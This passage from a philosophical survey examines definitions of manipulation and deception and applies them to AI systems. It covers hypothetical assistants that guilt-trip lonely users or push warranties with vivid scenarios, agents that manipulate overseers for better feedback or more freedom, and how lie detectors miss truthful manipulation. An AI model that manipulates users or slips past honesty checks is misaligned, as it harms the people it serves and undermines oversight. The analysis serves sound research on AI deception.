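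Anne Barnhill (2014) keeps the ideals but adds that the influence must make the target fall short of them in ways that are typically not in her self-interest, or likely not in her self-interest in the circumstances. By this definition, the friends who left articles about calories where the martini lover would see them probably didn't manipulate her, because she was better off sober. Susser and colleagues used the same example to show that they did.

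The trickery account gives the same verdicts on the voter as Renzo's. In the fair version, her beliefs are true and she attends to things that matter. In the lopsided version, each belief is true, but she has a mistaken impression of how the candidates compare, and one could reasonably call this deception too.

Cohen doubts that manipulation has to leave anyone with a faulty mental state. He imagines a beggar who waits until a family walks into a shop that sells expensive chocolates before asking the father for money. The father gives, with his children looking on and his hand already in his pocket. He believes in giving to people in need and doesn't fall short of any ideal. Cohen calls this manipulation, though it could be seen as just good timing, like a charity collecting in December. If it is manipulation, AI systems that learn when each user is most receptive would need monitoring even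 if there were nothing wrong with their messages.

### Pressure

Trickery accounts have more trouble with nagging. The teenager's parents don't form any false beliefs about the phone. They become irritated, but irritation is a fitting response to being nagged. In a nastier example from Klenk, Mark, a terrible cook, tells his wife Carola to eat what he has made or he will hurt himself. He wants her to eat the food, and it isn't obvious that he is trying to give her any faulty mental state.

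These influences seem to work by pressure, making it worse for someone to refuse. In an early example from Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King's 1986 history of informed consent, a patient isn't convinced that he needs a drug but takes it because the doctor will be upset otherwise. Still, it seems wrong to define manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion, because a surgeon who says "90% survival" exerts no pressure. The amount of pressure also doesn't reliably separate manipulation from coercion. Cohen compares a gang member who will beat you up unless you hand over your shoes with a bored rich man who offers a million dollars for them. The million may be harder to refuse, but only the gang member coerces you.

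Most philosophers who write about pressure therefore treat it as one form of manipulation, alongside trickery. This fits ordinary usage well, but it doesn't explain why we use one word for two such different things.

Noggle (2025), in *Manipulation*, tries to solve the puzzle by replacing trickery with the broader idea of a mistake. On his mistake account, manipulation is influence that works by introducing a mistake into the target's mental states or processes. Such mistakes include false beliefs, unfitting emotions and weakness of will, or *akrasia*, which is doing one thing while judging that another would be better.

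On this account, pressure is manipulative when it is too weak to make yielding the best choice but works because weakness of will leads people to yield anyway. Suppose a teenager wants a phone and the parents think it is a bad idea. If the teenager found a way to make refusal truly not worth it, the parents would be right to give in, and the teenager would have bargained with them or coerced them. With nagging, the parents still judge that refusing is worth a month of whining, but they give in because the whining is happening now and the harm from the phone is some way off.

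Cohen doubts that yielding to pressure always involves a mistake. In one of his examples, a couple disagree over a camping trip. Before they settle it, one of them calls out to the children, "Who wants to go on a camping trip?", and the children cheer. The other parent gives in, correctly judging that the trip is now better than disappointing them. This looks like manipulation by pressure, but the parent who yields isn't weak-willed.

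In another example, someone dithers between two options, although everybody can see which he will choose. A friend worried that the chance will pass rushes and badgers him until he shouts out that same choice. He has made no mistake about what to choose. More generally, Cohen argues that well-adjusted people give way to some social pressure because others may see things they don't, and that it would be odd to call this a failing.

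Noggle could answer the second example by saying that the badgered man's anxiety is itself out of proportion, even though his choice is right. The camping trip is harder to answer. A defender could say that the first parent manipulated the situation and not the other parent's mind. Joel Rudinow's 1978 paper on manipulation describes a case of this kind, in which a man pretends to be suicidal so that a police officer will take him to a psychiatric ward. The psychiatrist sees through him, but the hospital's rules oblige her to admit him at the officer's request. He tricked the officer, but he got the psychiatrist to admit him only by exploiting the rules.

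Noggle's early work excluded cases where someone alters the victim's circumstances instead of the victim. Cohen thinks that the two kinds of case blend into each other and that an account of manipulation must now include both, because so much influence works by designing the choices people face. He seems to be right at least about software, since the shop's customers encounter both their circumstances and the shop's influence on the same screen.

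### Settling for a list

People who build AI systems may not need to know what trickery and pressure have in common. Kenton and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, reviewed much of this literature and proposed a definition that accepts any of its main ideas. A language agent, meaning an AI system that acts by producing text, communicates manipulatively if a human registers something from it and responds in a way that benefits the agent, where the response results from at least one of three causes:

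- The human's rational deliberation has been bypassed.
- The human has adopted a faulty mental state.
- The human is under pressure, because the agent imposes a cost for not doing what it says.

The agent "benefits", in the technical sense used here, if the human's response improves its score on the objective it was trained for, or on another objective that its behaviour suggests it has picked up. This condition is meant to separate manipulation from error. A chatbot may frighten someone by accident with a clumsy phrase, and changing its objective would not reliably prevent that. But if frightening people raises its score, the problem is systematic and the objective needs fixing. The definition doesn't require the agent to intend anything.

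Kenton and colleagues were particularly worried that an agent might manipulate people into giving it better feedback, as Williams and Carroll's models later did with simulated users, or talk a human overseer into giving it more freedom, such as access to the internet. They therefore preferred a definition that was too broad to one that was too narrow. They admitted that theirs covers jokes that depend on a brief false belief and stories with a twist, though a clear label saying that the agent is providing entertainment might exempt some of these.

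Klenk has several objections to defining manipulation as a list of alternatives. Such a definition has the faults of every item on the list, so if "bypassed deliberation" wrongly covers trusted testimony, the whole definition does too. It also leaves out what the alternatives have in common. And because the alternatives need different remedies, a company that promised "no manipulation" would have to explain each time which kind it meant.

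He also doubts that software could apply such a list by scanning text, because the same words, such as "You promised to give it to me!", may be part of a guilt trip or a fair complaint.

These objections matter more for some uses of the definition than for others. A laboratory testing a model before release can tolerate many false alarms, because someone can look at the flagged conversations and dismiss the jokes, but a regulator who fines companies for manipulation can't. The objection about scanning text applies to both. The benefit condition partly answers it, since testers can check whether a type of message raises the model's score even if they can't recognise it by its wording.

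### Paradigms without a definition

After so many counterexamples, some philosophers suspect that no definition will work. Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that manipulation is linked to deceptiveness, pressure, shrewdness and other features, of which no single one is either necessary or sufficient. Cohen (2025), in *Manipulation*, develops this into a theory. He treats manipulation as a cluster concept, which means that an influence counts by resembling the clearest examples, and the more of the relevant features it has, the closer it comes to them. He lists ten:

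- what kind of intention the influencer has
- how intense that intention is
- getting into the target's head
- exploiting a psychological vulnerability
- bypassing or subverting rational control
- a lack of transparency
- the effect on the target
- whether the influence is for the influencer's own sake
- making the target a pawn in a grand plan
- how little one would expect such influence in the situation

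According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of his book, a metaphor unites the features: to see an influence as manipulation is to see it as operating a person like a mechanism.

The voter's case has some of these features. The campaign studied what moves people like her, and it acted in its own interest as part of a larger plan. But it didn't exploit a weakness or bypass her reasoning, it was open about who it was, and people expect campaigns to campaign. So the fair version is a marginal case, and the lopsided version is closer to the paradigm because it affects her worse and is less transparent. This seems a reasonable description of how people would react, and it explains why they keep disagreeing about such cases, since they may weigh the features differently.

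However, a cluster concept can't settle disputes about borderline cases, and Cohen accepts that there is no sharp boundary. A chatbot designer who wants to know whether a message is allowed will learn only that it is manipulative to some degree. Barnhill suggests identifying the feature of the influence that prompted the accusation and asking whether influence of that sort is a problem. The designer can then discuss, for example, whether it is acceptable to exploit loneliness without first agreeing on what manipulation is.

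### The test cases

Gorin, Renzo and Noggle (in his 1996 paper) all require the influence to be deliberate. The table ignores that requirement and shows only whether each influence works in the way the account describes. "Some customers" means that the verdict varies by customer.

| Account | Voter, fair version | Voter, lopsided version | Fraudster's texts | Cancellation page | Assistant and lonely users |
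|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-rational input to deliberation | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gorin: fails to track reasons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Renzo: makes people fall short of their reasons | No | Yes | Yes | Some customers | Yes |
| Trickery | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mistake account | No | Yes | Yes | Some customers | Yes |
| Kenton and colleagues: any of three causes, with a benefit to the agent | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
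| Cohen: resemblance to paradigms | Slight | Moderate | Strong | Moderate | Strong |

Nearly every definition easily counts the fraudster's texts as manipulation. The exception is the definition by Kenton and colleagues, because the mother's payment benefits the fraudster but doesn't raise the chatbot's score. They designed the definition to find manipulation that an agent's own objective encourages, so this is more a limit on its use than a mistake. But a company that relied on it alone to check its chatbot's writing would miss the fraud.

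The accounts disagree most about the cancellation page. Nothing on it is false and nobody's frustration is misplaced, so there is no trickery. The mistake account can still count it as manipulation. Suppose a customer pays £10 a month for a subscription that she no longer uses and that will run for another year. Cancelling it is a nuisance that she would pay £30 to avoid. She should cancel, since keeping the subscription will cost her £120. But each evening she compares £30 worth of trouble now with £10 for one more month, and puts it off. This is weakness of will, so on the mistake account the page manipulates her.

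Now suppose the software switches to an even more exhausting design, and she would pay £150 to avoid the nuisance of cancelling. Keeping the subscription costs her less than that, so she makes no mistake when she gives up, and on the mistake account the worse page no longer manipulates her. Noggle could reply that pressure counts as coercion when it is reasonable to give in to it, and that coercion is hardly better than manipulation. Still, nobody has threatened her, and it seems odd that the shop could stop manipulating its customers by making it harder for them to leave.

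Most of the accounts count the assistant's behaviour as manipulation for the same reason. Assuming that nothing is hurt when the user says "good night", her guilt doesn't fit the situation, and it keeps her from going to bed or calling a friend. Another user might get the same reply, know that it is only text, and stay for ten more minutes because he enjoys it, as he might enjoy a sentimental film. He would be making no mistake and responding sensibly to his reasons. On Renzo's account and Noggle's, the assistant manipulates her but not him, so these accounts, like the hidden influence account, make manipulation depend partly on the target.

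## How manipulation differs from deception

The lonely user may wrongly believe that something is hurt when she says "good night" to the assistant. Perhaps the simplest complaint about the assistant is that it deceives her. Whether it does depends on what counts as deception, and philosophers disagree about that too.

On the traditional definition, deceiving someone means intentionally causing them to hold a false belief that the deceiver doesn't share. The philosopher Thomas Carson's version, which Cohen quotes in *Manipulation and Deception* (2018), also covers causing someone to keep a false belief they already had.

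Lying differs from deception. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), on the most widely accepted definition, to lie is to tell someone something one believes to be false, intending them to believe it. A lie can fail to deceive. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his guards that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, which he thinks is false. The comrade happens to be there, so the prisoner has lied without deceiving them about where the man is. People can also deceive without lying. For example, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week, and she answers that Valentino has had glandular fever for a fortnight. This is true, but it suggests she hasn't seen him, when she went out with him last night.

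Someone who sincerely passes on a mistake neither lies nor deceives, on these definitions. Many chatbot "hallucinations", meaning false statements that a model produces incidentally, seem to be like this. Thormann, in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, imagines a language model that has learned from internet forums that there is a seahorse emoji, when there isn't one. It tells a user that the emoji exists and links to a forum post as evidence. The user now believes something false, but the answer matches what the model represents as true. A model that makes a claim it represents as false, because the claim keeps customers talking, is a much better candidate for deception, even though its words could be identical. Counting a chatbot's false statements therefore doesn't measure how often it deceives people.

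### The view that all manipulation is deceptive

Robert Goodin's *Manipulatory Politics* (1980) treats manipulation as a kind of deceptive influence. The idea is attractive because many typical manipulators, including Iago, are also deceivers. Cohen (2023), in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, considers Radim Bělohrad's defence of it the most developed. Bělohrad holds that manipulators always hide their real intentions and so always give their targets a false belief about what they are up to. He counts causing that belief as deception.

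Cohen thinks that manipulators don't always conceal their intentions. For example, Dan feels lazy, so he tells John that a maths problem is too hard for him but that John could surely solve it in no time. John knows he has a weakness for flattery and sees exactly what Dan is doing, but he solves the problem anyway. Bělohrad replies that we should ask whether manipulators could *state* their intentions and still succeed. Cohen answers that placebos seem to help patients even when doctors openly describe them as placebos. It isn't obvious that these doctors manipulate anyone in the ordinary sense, so John is probably the better example.

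Bělohrad can still say, as Susser and colleagues do about guilt trips, that open influence is really coercion if the target can't resist it. But drug companies often send attractive sales representatives to doctors, who know why the representatives are being so charming. The practice presumably works, since companies keep paying for it, and it would be absurd to say that the doctors were coerced. Cohen adds that people usually have more control over an influence they can see. So if open flattery were coercive, hidden flattery should be even more so, leaving little manipulation for Bělohrad's theory to describe.

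Cohen also denies that concealing an intention is always deception. In one example, Nicole needs a shelf and is about to buy one when she remembers that her neighbour Isaac, who has felt worthless since his stroke, used to be proud of his carpentry. She asks him to make it. Isaac mistakenly thinks she came because she needed his help, and doesn't realise she is trying to help him. Cohen says she manipulated him but didn't deceive him, because she really did need a shelf and neighbours don't owe each other a full account of their motives.

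This example is less convincing than John's. Nicole expected Isaac to form a false belief and wanted him to, so on Carson's definition she did deceive him, though kindly. Cohen's verdict depends on a further condition, that deceivers must breach some expectation of openness. But one clear case of open manipulation is enough to refute the claim that all manipulation is deceptive, and John's case and the teenager's nagging both seem to qualify.

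### Bad information and bad reasoning

Cohen (2018) argues that the traditional definition of deception is too broad because it covers many cases that are only manipulation. On this view, deception creates a false belief by giving false information to someone whose judgment is working normally, whereas manipulation does so by making the person's judgment work badly.

In Cohen's main example, a drug company makes its tranquillisers blue because people associate blue with calm. Customers wrongly come to believe that the blue pills are stronger than a rival's orange ones, which are otherwise identical. The company intended this, so on the traditional definition it deceived them. But pills have to be some colour, and a colour isn't a claim that can be true or false. Cohen concludes that the company manipulated its customers without deceiving them. He says the same about a shopkeeper whose customers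 pay 3% more by credit card than in cash. The shopkeeper calls the difference a discount for cash, while the shop next door calls the same difference a surcharge for cards, and people wrongly conclude that his shop is cheaper.

Mary's answer about Valentino is literally true, but it conveys that she hasn't seen him, and Cohen counts a false message of this kind as a falsehood. People can also convey such messages without words, as in Kant's example of a man who packs his suitcase in plain view so that others will think he is leaving on a journey. On Cohen's view, this is deception because people commonly take packing to mean that someone is about to travel, whereas nobody takes blue to mean "stronger than the orange ones".

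Fallis (2024), in *Deceiving versus manipulating*, objects that Cohen's definition of deception excludes clear cases, and proposes a definition based on evidence instead. He also disputes Cohen's claim that deception is morally worse than manipulation. Fallis thinks that what Cohen calls non-deceptive manipulation is even more common than Cohen suggests, especially online. If Cohen were right that deception is worse, much of what happens online would be morally better than old-fashioned deception, which is hard to believe.

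Cohen argues that deception is worse because we have a strict duty not to tell people falsehoods but at most a weaker duty to make sure they reason well. This is plausible for a shopkeeper who happens to phrase his prices one way, but less plausible for a company that tests a hundred phrasings to find the one that confuses customers most. The company is actively making people reason worse, which goes beyond failing to help them.

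The philosopher Vladimir Krstić rejects Cohen's argument for narrowing the traditional definition. In the strongest form of the argument, an influence is either manipulative, because it compromises someone's reasoning, or deceptive, because it gives them misleading evidence, but not both. But a single influence can do both, as when Iago plants the handkerchief and also makes Othello too jealous to examine it carefully. The distinction between bad information and bad reasoning is still useful for describing how an influence misleads people.

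### Lies that may not be manipulation

On Noggle's account, all deception is manipulation, because a false belief is one of the mistakes that manipulators induce. Krstić and Chantelle Saville similarly classify deception as manipulation that is purposeful and covert. If manipulation is always covert, as the hidden influence account holds, their view implies that manipulation and deception are the same thing.

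In 2018 Cohen favoured treating deception as a kind of manipulation, but he argued against this view in a 2023 article. One of his examples is Larry, who makes up beautiful stories whenever people ask him questions and doesn't care what effect the stories have. Cohen says Larry deceives people without manipulating them, because manipulators have to want to influence someone. But if Larry doesn't intend anyone to believe him, he isn't deceiving anyone on the traditional definition either, so the example will persuade only people who already accept a looser definition of deception.

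Cohen's better example is Smith, who wakes up in a terrible mood. A stranger asks him whether the street leads to the market. Smith knows it does, but he fears a second question, so he says "No clue!" and the stranger walks on. Smith lied, and he wanted the stranger to believe him, but Cohen doesn't think he manipulated the stranger. Manipulators typically work out what will move a person and use it to make that person part of their plans, whereas Smith gave the stranger no thought and just wanted him to go away.

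Noggle could reply that this was very crude manipulation, and that we hesitate to call it that only because so little was at stake. Cohen admits that his argument isn't decisive. The case for manipulation without deception is therefore stronger than the case for deception without manipulation, and someone could accept only the first. Cohen accepts both, so on his view manipulation and deception overlap but neither contains the other.

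His discussion of Smith also implies that misleading people with the truth may be more manipulative than lying to them. Mary had to predict what John would infer from news of an illness, while Smith didn't need to know anything about how the stranger thinks.

### Four ways to sell a warranty

Suppose an online shop's AI assistant sells a three-year warranty on a washing machine for £90. About 5 in 100 of these machines break down in that time, and a repair costs £150. Customers without the warranty will therefore pay £7.50 on average, so most people shouldn't buy it. One customer mentions that she is about to have a baby. Let's assume for now that the assistant knows these facts and intends the effects of its messages, as a human salesperson would.

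| What the assistant does | Is anything false? | Is it deceptive? | Is it manipulative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells her that one in three machines breaks down, and asks how she would cope with a newborn | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gives the correct figure, then describes a flooded kitchen and a screaming baby each time she declines | No | No, unless all manipulation is | Yes |
| Says "no" when she asks whether the shop can post her the terms, because it wants to end the conversation | Yes: the shop can | Yes | Disputed: yes for Noggle, no for Cohen |
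| States the price, the breakdown rate and the usual repair bill, and leaves the choice to her | No | No | No, on most accounts |

The customer who hears about the flooded kitchen makes a mistake even though she has the facts right. She knows the odds, and she may even tell herself that the warranty is a waste of money but still buy it because she can't get the picture out of her head.

Her case is harder to classify if the assistant leaves out the correct figure and tells her that hundreds of these machines broke down last year, which could easily be true of a popular model. If she now thinks that breakdowns are common, and the assistant intended her to, it deceived her on the traditional definition. On Cohen's 2018 view, whether it deceived her depends on how she formed that belief, though she buys the same bad warranty either way. A sensible listener might take "hundreds" to mean "a large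 share", in which case the assistant conveyed a falsehood and deceived her. But if she overestimates the risk only because the flood was so vivid, the assistant manipulated her without deceiving her.

The brief "no" about posting the terms is disputed for the same reason as Smith's answer to the stranger. On Gorin's account, even the plain statement of facts would be manipulation if the assistant thought she had no good reason to buy the warranty and gave her the facts only because they tend to produce sales.

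### Definitions of deception for AI

In the warranty example, we assumed that the assistant has knowledge and intentions. Researchers who define deception for AI systems can't easily assume this, and they have dealt with the problem in different ways.

Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, keep the traditional definition but restate its terms so that they apply to behaviour. A structural causal game is a diagram of which choices and events affect which others, and of what each player can observe. In such a game, an agent *believes* a claim if it acts as though it knew the claim to be true and would have acted differently had it known the claim to be false. It *intends* an effect, roughly, if bringing about that effect was its reason for acting. One agent then deceives another about a claim if three conditions hold:

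1. It intends to bring about the other agent's decision.
2. The other agent believes the claim, and the claim is false.
3. It doesn't believe the claim itself.

They illustrate this with a war game. A defender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the defender knows which. It either stands firm or retreats, and an opponent then decides whether to attack, which is worth doing only if the defender is weak. The defender gets 2 points if it isn't attacked, and 1 point for standing firm if it is strong or retreating if it is weak. Suppose the opponent attacks only defenders that retreat. A weak defender then gets 2 points for standing firm and 1 point for retreating, so it stands firm.

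The opponent sees the defender standing firm and holds off, which is the right decision nine times out of ten. In the remaining case, the defender is weak, but the opponent acts as though it were strong. The opponent would have attacked had it known the truth, and the defender stood firm to prevent that attack. The weak defender doesn't count as believing that it is strong, because it would stand firm whether it was strong or not. It has therefore deceived its opponent without making a statement.

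The definition rightly excludes a tennis umpire who makes a wrong call in good faith. It also excludes a submarine whose honest message about a minefield reaches another submarine garbled by noise. Its weakness, as Ward and colleagues acknowledge, is that behaviour may not reveal what an agent believes or intends.

Judith Simon drops the requirement that deception be intentional. In the Blog of the APA's *Generative AI and Four Types of Deception* (2025), she argues that deception does the same damage whether or not anyone intended it, that we often can't tell whether anyone did, and that a broader definition makes it easier to hold developers responsible. She compares it to discrimination. A hiring practice can be discriminatory because it affects one group worse than another, even if nobody can prove the employer meant it to. One of her four types of deception is misleading people about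 an AI system's capabilities, such as empathy. So on her definition, the assistant does deceive the lonely user if the user thinks it was hurt.

Simon accepts that this makes it harder to distinguish being deceived from making a mistake. That may be acceptable when deciding who should pay for the damage, but it is a problem for whoever has to fix the system. Fixing the model's error about the seahorse emoji requires better information. But if a model produces false statements because they raise its score, better information won't help, and the developer has to change what the score rewards.

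Krstić's *functional analysis of human deception* proposes, as a compromise, that people deceive when the function of their behaviour is to mislead, whether or not they intend it to. He points out that animals and plants deceive, though most can't form intentions. For AI, this would make the history of the behaviour important. If training kept the replies that sound hurt because users believed them, their function is plausibly to mislead. But that isn't their function if training kept them because lonely users enjoyed them without believing them and pressed the thumbs-up button.

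Thormann discusses two other definitions that avoid attributing beliefs or intentions to the system. Leonard Dung's definition says that a system can deceive if it can cause false beliefs and does so because they serve its goals. Having a goal, in his sense, means only that mentioning the goal helps to explain the system's behaviour. Christian Tarsney's definition depends on whether a statement moves people away from what they would believe if they were well informed.

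Thormann objects that purely behavioural definitions like these miss what is strategic about deception. An opossum that plays dead by reflex makes a predator believe something false, which helps the opossum survive, but it needn't have any idea what the predator believes. A chatbot may likewise agree with everything its users say simply because disagreeing got it poor ratings. Researchers usually mean more than this by "strategic deception". Thormann quotes Park and colleagues (2024), who use the term for systems that deceive because they have reasoned that doing so can promote a goal.

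Thormann's own definition of strategic deception relies on simplified versions of belief and desire, which are internal states that work together to guide behaviour. Even a thermostat has them, since it registers one temperature, has another as its target, and turns on the heating if the room is too cold. A system deceives strategically if it causes someone to believe something that the system itself represents as false, and does so because it "desires" them to believe it and "believes" that its behaviour will have this effect. A thermostat can't do this because it doesn't represent what anyone thinks.

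This would pick out the systems that can adapt a deception to each listener, which are probably the most dangerous ones. Some evidence suggests that language models have the necessary parts. Thormann cites research by Zhu and colleagues, who trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activity to identify what characters in a story believed. It is still unknown whether models use such representations to mislead people.

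But Thormann's narrow definition leaves out a chatbot that flatters people automatically, and even a crude habit like this can do a lot of harm if millions of people talk to the same system. A narrow definition seems better for finding dangerous abilities, and a broad one like Simon's for deciding who is responsible for harm, as long as nobody assumes that a system with a low score under one definition would also score low under the other.

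### What honesty tests miss

One way to catch deceptive models is with a lie detector, which examines a model's internal activity for signs that it represents its own output as false. This might well catch the claim that one in three washing machines breaks down. But it would miss deception without a false statement, like Mary's answer or a weak defender's decision to stand firm. Thormann suggests looking instead for internal activity that represents the output as giving someone a false belief, and checking whether the deception stops when researchers interfere with that activity.

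A detector of this kind could catch Mary, but it would miss the flooded kitchen, because the customer who buys that warranty believes nothing false about it. It would also miss the shop's exhausting cancellation page. So a system could pass a perfect test for deception and still manipulate people.

Training a system to be honest could make this kind of manipulation more common. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 30% of customers buy the warranty after hearing that one in three machines breaks down, 25% after hearing the correct figure and the flooded kitchen, and 5% after hearing the plain facts. If the shop rewards the assistant for sales, training will favour the false claim. If the shop then adds a heavy penalty for false statements, training will favour the flooded kitchen over the plain facts. The shop could truthfully advertise that its assistant never lies, while selling five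 times as many warranties as it would if the assistant gave only the plain facts. To notice the problem, testers would have to compare what customers buy after the assistant's usual messages with what they buy after the plain facts, and then work out what explains the difference.

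## Whether manipulation requires an intention

If we stop assuming that the assistant selling warranties has intentions, there is a short argument that no AI system ever manipulates anyone:

1. Manipulation requires an intention.
2. AI systems don't have intentions.
3. Therefore, AI systems don't manipulate.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. The second premise depends partly on how AI systems work, but we can test the first on people and institutions. If some human manipulation involves no intention, the argument fails however AI systems work.

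The conclusion wouldn't excuse the fraudster, who uses the chatbot as a tool to manipulate the mother. Jongepier and Klenk point out that technology without intentions could still make a person's manipulation more effective. The argument matters for the cancellation page and the flattering assistant, where no human chose the method.

The first premise has some intuitive support. The philosopher Marcia Baron asks us to imagine someone who apologises for manipulating a friend, adding that they didn't mean to and hadn't realised they were doing it. This apology sounds strange, whereas "I'm sorry I stepped on your foot, I didn't mean to" doesn't.

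Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, adds the example of Alice, who spends an evening scrolling through photos of her friends at parties and feels worse and worse about staying at home. Her friend Brandon then happens to message her with an invitation to a concert, and she accepts. Her anxious mood may have led her to decide badly, but Brandon didn't manipulate her, because he knew nothing about her mood and so couldn't have meant to exploit it.

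But Brandon did have an intention, since he wanted Alice to come to the concert. So if manipulation requires an intention, we need to know which one.

### Four things a manipulator might intend

Iago wants Othello to turn against his wife. He also chooses to bring this about with a planted handkerchief, wants Othello's suspicion to be unfounded, and may well think of himself as a manipulator. These are four different intentions:

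- to change what the target does, thinks or feels
- to use this particular means
- to induce something faulty, such as a false belief or a bad reason
- to manipulate, under that description

Baron requires only an aim to change the target and a certain carelessness about the means. Jason Hanna suggests that manipulation, or at least one kind of it, involves intentionally using non-rational means that make the target's deliberation worse. On his wording, the influencer has to intend the means but needn't intend the damage. Noggle, in his 1996 paper, Massimo Renzo and Claudia Mills require more. Mills says that manipulators offer reasons they know are bad, disguised as good ones. None of these philosophers requires manipulators to think of their actions as manipulation.

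The table shows which of these intentions the people in the test cases have.

| Intention | Required by | Fraudster | Shop's manager | Company behind the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To change the target | Baron | Yes | Yes: he wants customers to buy and renew | Only vaguely: it wants people to like the assistant |
| To use this means | Hanna | Yes | No: he has never seen the page | No |
| To induce something faulty | Noggle (1996), Mills, Renzo | Yes | No | No |
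| To manipulate, so described | None of them | Perhaps | No | No |

In *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, the workshop draft of her account, Barnhill defines manipulation as *intentionally* making someone fall short of certain ideals. The definition she published in 2014 omits "intentionally", and she is agnostic about whether manipulation requires an intention.

### Do manipulators aim at something faulty?

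Well-meaning manipulators seem to be counterexamples to the view that manipulation aims at something faulty. In Barnhill's draft, a nurse who wants a stubborn patient to be healthy gets him to take his heart medicine by saying flirtatiously, "You're not going to make me beg, are you?" The heroine of the film *Amélie* secretly sets out to make people happy, and convinces a widow that the husband who abandoned her had wanted to come back before he died. The philosopher Kate Manne discusses the film in an early workshop paper, *On Leaving Well Enough Alone*, and calls such behaviour paternalistic manipulation.

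However, people intend their means as well as their ends. Amélie's plan works only if the widow believes something false, so Amélie intends a faulty belief, even though her purpose is kind. The nurse arguably intends the patient to take his medicine for the wrong reason, to please her rather than to protect his heart, and Renzo's account covers this.

A better counterexample is Klenk's school cafeteria manager, who puts healthy food where pupils are most likely to pick it up. The manager wants them to eat salad, and Klenk says the manager at most accepts, as a side effect, that they choose it in a poor way. It would make no difference to the manager if they all chose it after careful thought. But many people would deny that arranging salads is manipulation, so the example will persuade only those who already think such nudges are manipulative.

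Noggle (1996) holds that the influencer decides what counts as faulty. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, tests this view with a man called Egon, who values only the satisfaction of his own desires. Egon sincerely believes that other people's beliefs and emotions are ideal when they serve his interests. He lies to people and plays on their feelings, but he never leads them away from what he thinks is ideal for them, so on Noggle's account he never manipulates anyone.

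That seems clearly wrong. Werner considers the reply that Egon sounds like a clinical case and so may tell us little about ordinary people. But psychologists routinely describe people with such personalities as manipulative. We could instead judge faults by an objective standard, as Hanna prefers, and say that Egon intends states of mind that are in fact faulty. But he doesn't intend them *as* faulty, and if he still counts as a manipulator, it is hard to see why manipulators would need any particular view about whether they are making someone's thinking worse.

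### An aim and recklessness

Baron's 2014 account avoids these problems. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that it is enough to aim to get other people to do what one wants while being reckless about how. Egon easily meets this condition, but Brandon doesn't, because inviting a friend to a concert isn't reckless.

Baron also holds that manipulators needn't be aware of their aim. This is compatible with her example of the strange apology if the apology is strange because the speaker denies having had any aim at all. A manipulator could quite naturally say, "I wanted you to come so badly that I didn't think about what I was doing to you."

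Whether the shop's manager is a manipulator now depends on what he knew. In criminal law, recklessness usually means taking a risk that one is aware of, while negligence means failing to notice a risk that one should have noticed. Suppose the software company had warned the manager that its product sometimes settles on pages that customers hate, and had offered to let him approve each design. If he declined because he was busy, he was reckless, and since he also wanted customers to renew, he manipulated them on Baron's account. If it never occurred to him that software could do this, he was at most negligent and probably did not manipulate them.

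Baron's account applies less well to the flattering assistant, because the company wanted people to find it helpful and had no particular idea of what lonely users should do. The engineer in the Instagram example is even further from being a manipulator, since he only wanted to show people videos that already interested them.

### Aims that people don't know they have

Manne argues that people can manipulate others without being aware of it. In an example from 2014, Joan gives extravagant presents to relatives who she thinks don't pay her enough attention, and the presents make them feel guilty. As Manne describes her, Joan seems to be trying to cause this guilt, although she doesn't consciously intend to and presumably sees herself as generous.

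Anyone who thinks manipulation requires a conscious intention can deny that Joan manipulates her relatives. But this is hard to believe if her presents get bigger after each forgotten birthday and stop when a nephew starts to phone every Sunday. In that case, the purpose of the presents seems to be to make her relatives feel guilty, whatever Joan tells herself.

Manne goes further with the case of Neal, who manipulates while trying not to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks people can behave manipulatively "despite consciously intending not to". For example, a father might promise himself that he won't make his daughter feel bad about moving abroad, and then mention in a brave voice how quiet the house has become. He plainly doesn't intend his remark as manipulation, but he could still want her to stay, and this could explain what he says and how he says it.

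These cases count against requiring awareness, but not necessarily against requiring intention. In *On Leaving Well Enough Alone*, Manne writes that manipulative behaviour has to be intentional. She considers this fairly innocuous because people can act intentionally without being fully deliberate or open with themselves. Jongepier and Klenk read her 2014 chapter as allowing something like unwitting manipulation. "Unwitting" fits Joan, who doesn't know what she is doing but is still, in some sense, doing it on purpose.

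Young children are a harder test. The encyclopedia notes that they sometimes act in ways we would naturally call manipulative, even when they are too young for complicated intentions. A toddler who has learned that crying gets her a biscuit may cry harder when her father looks round. Perhaps she cries in order to get the biscuit, but she has no idea that her father's pity is out of proportion. If manipulation requires an intention to induce something faulty, she is too young to manipulate anyone.

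Noggle accepted a similar conclusion about some older children. In his 1996 paper, he considers children who have an inflated sense of their own importance and sulk to get attention. If they really believe they are entitled to the attention, he says, they aren't acting manipulatively. This follows from his account, but many parents would disagree.

The encyclopedia also mentions people for whom manipulation has become a habit or part of their personality, including some with personality disorders. It may be unfair to blame them as much as Iago, but it would be odd to say that they can't manipulate at all. But people acting out of habit still seem able to have aims. An experienced driver changes gear without thinking, but she does it to go faster, and someone who flatters every new colleague out of habit may also want something from them.

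So the first premise is most plausible if "intention" means something undemanding, such as an aim that explains the behaviour and that the manipulator may be unaware of. But the argument about AI needs "intention" to mean the same thing in both premises, and it is less obvious that AI systems lack aims of this kind. We attributed an aim to Joan because of how her presents depended on her relatives' behaviour, and what software does can also depend on people's behaviour. If "intention" instead means a conscious plan, the second premise is easier to accept, but then Joan and the toddler are counterexamples to the first.

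### Manipulation without a manipulator

Each of these people has at least some aim. Allen Wood argued in 2014 that manipulation doesn't require even an aim, because advertising and markets can manipulate people without a manipulator. Baron replies that the advertisers are the manipulators.

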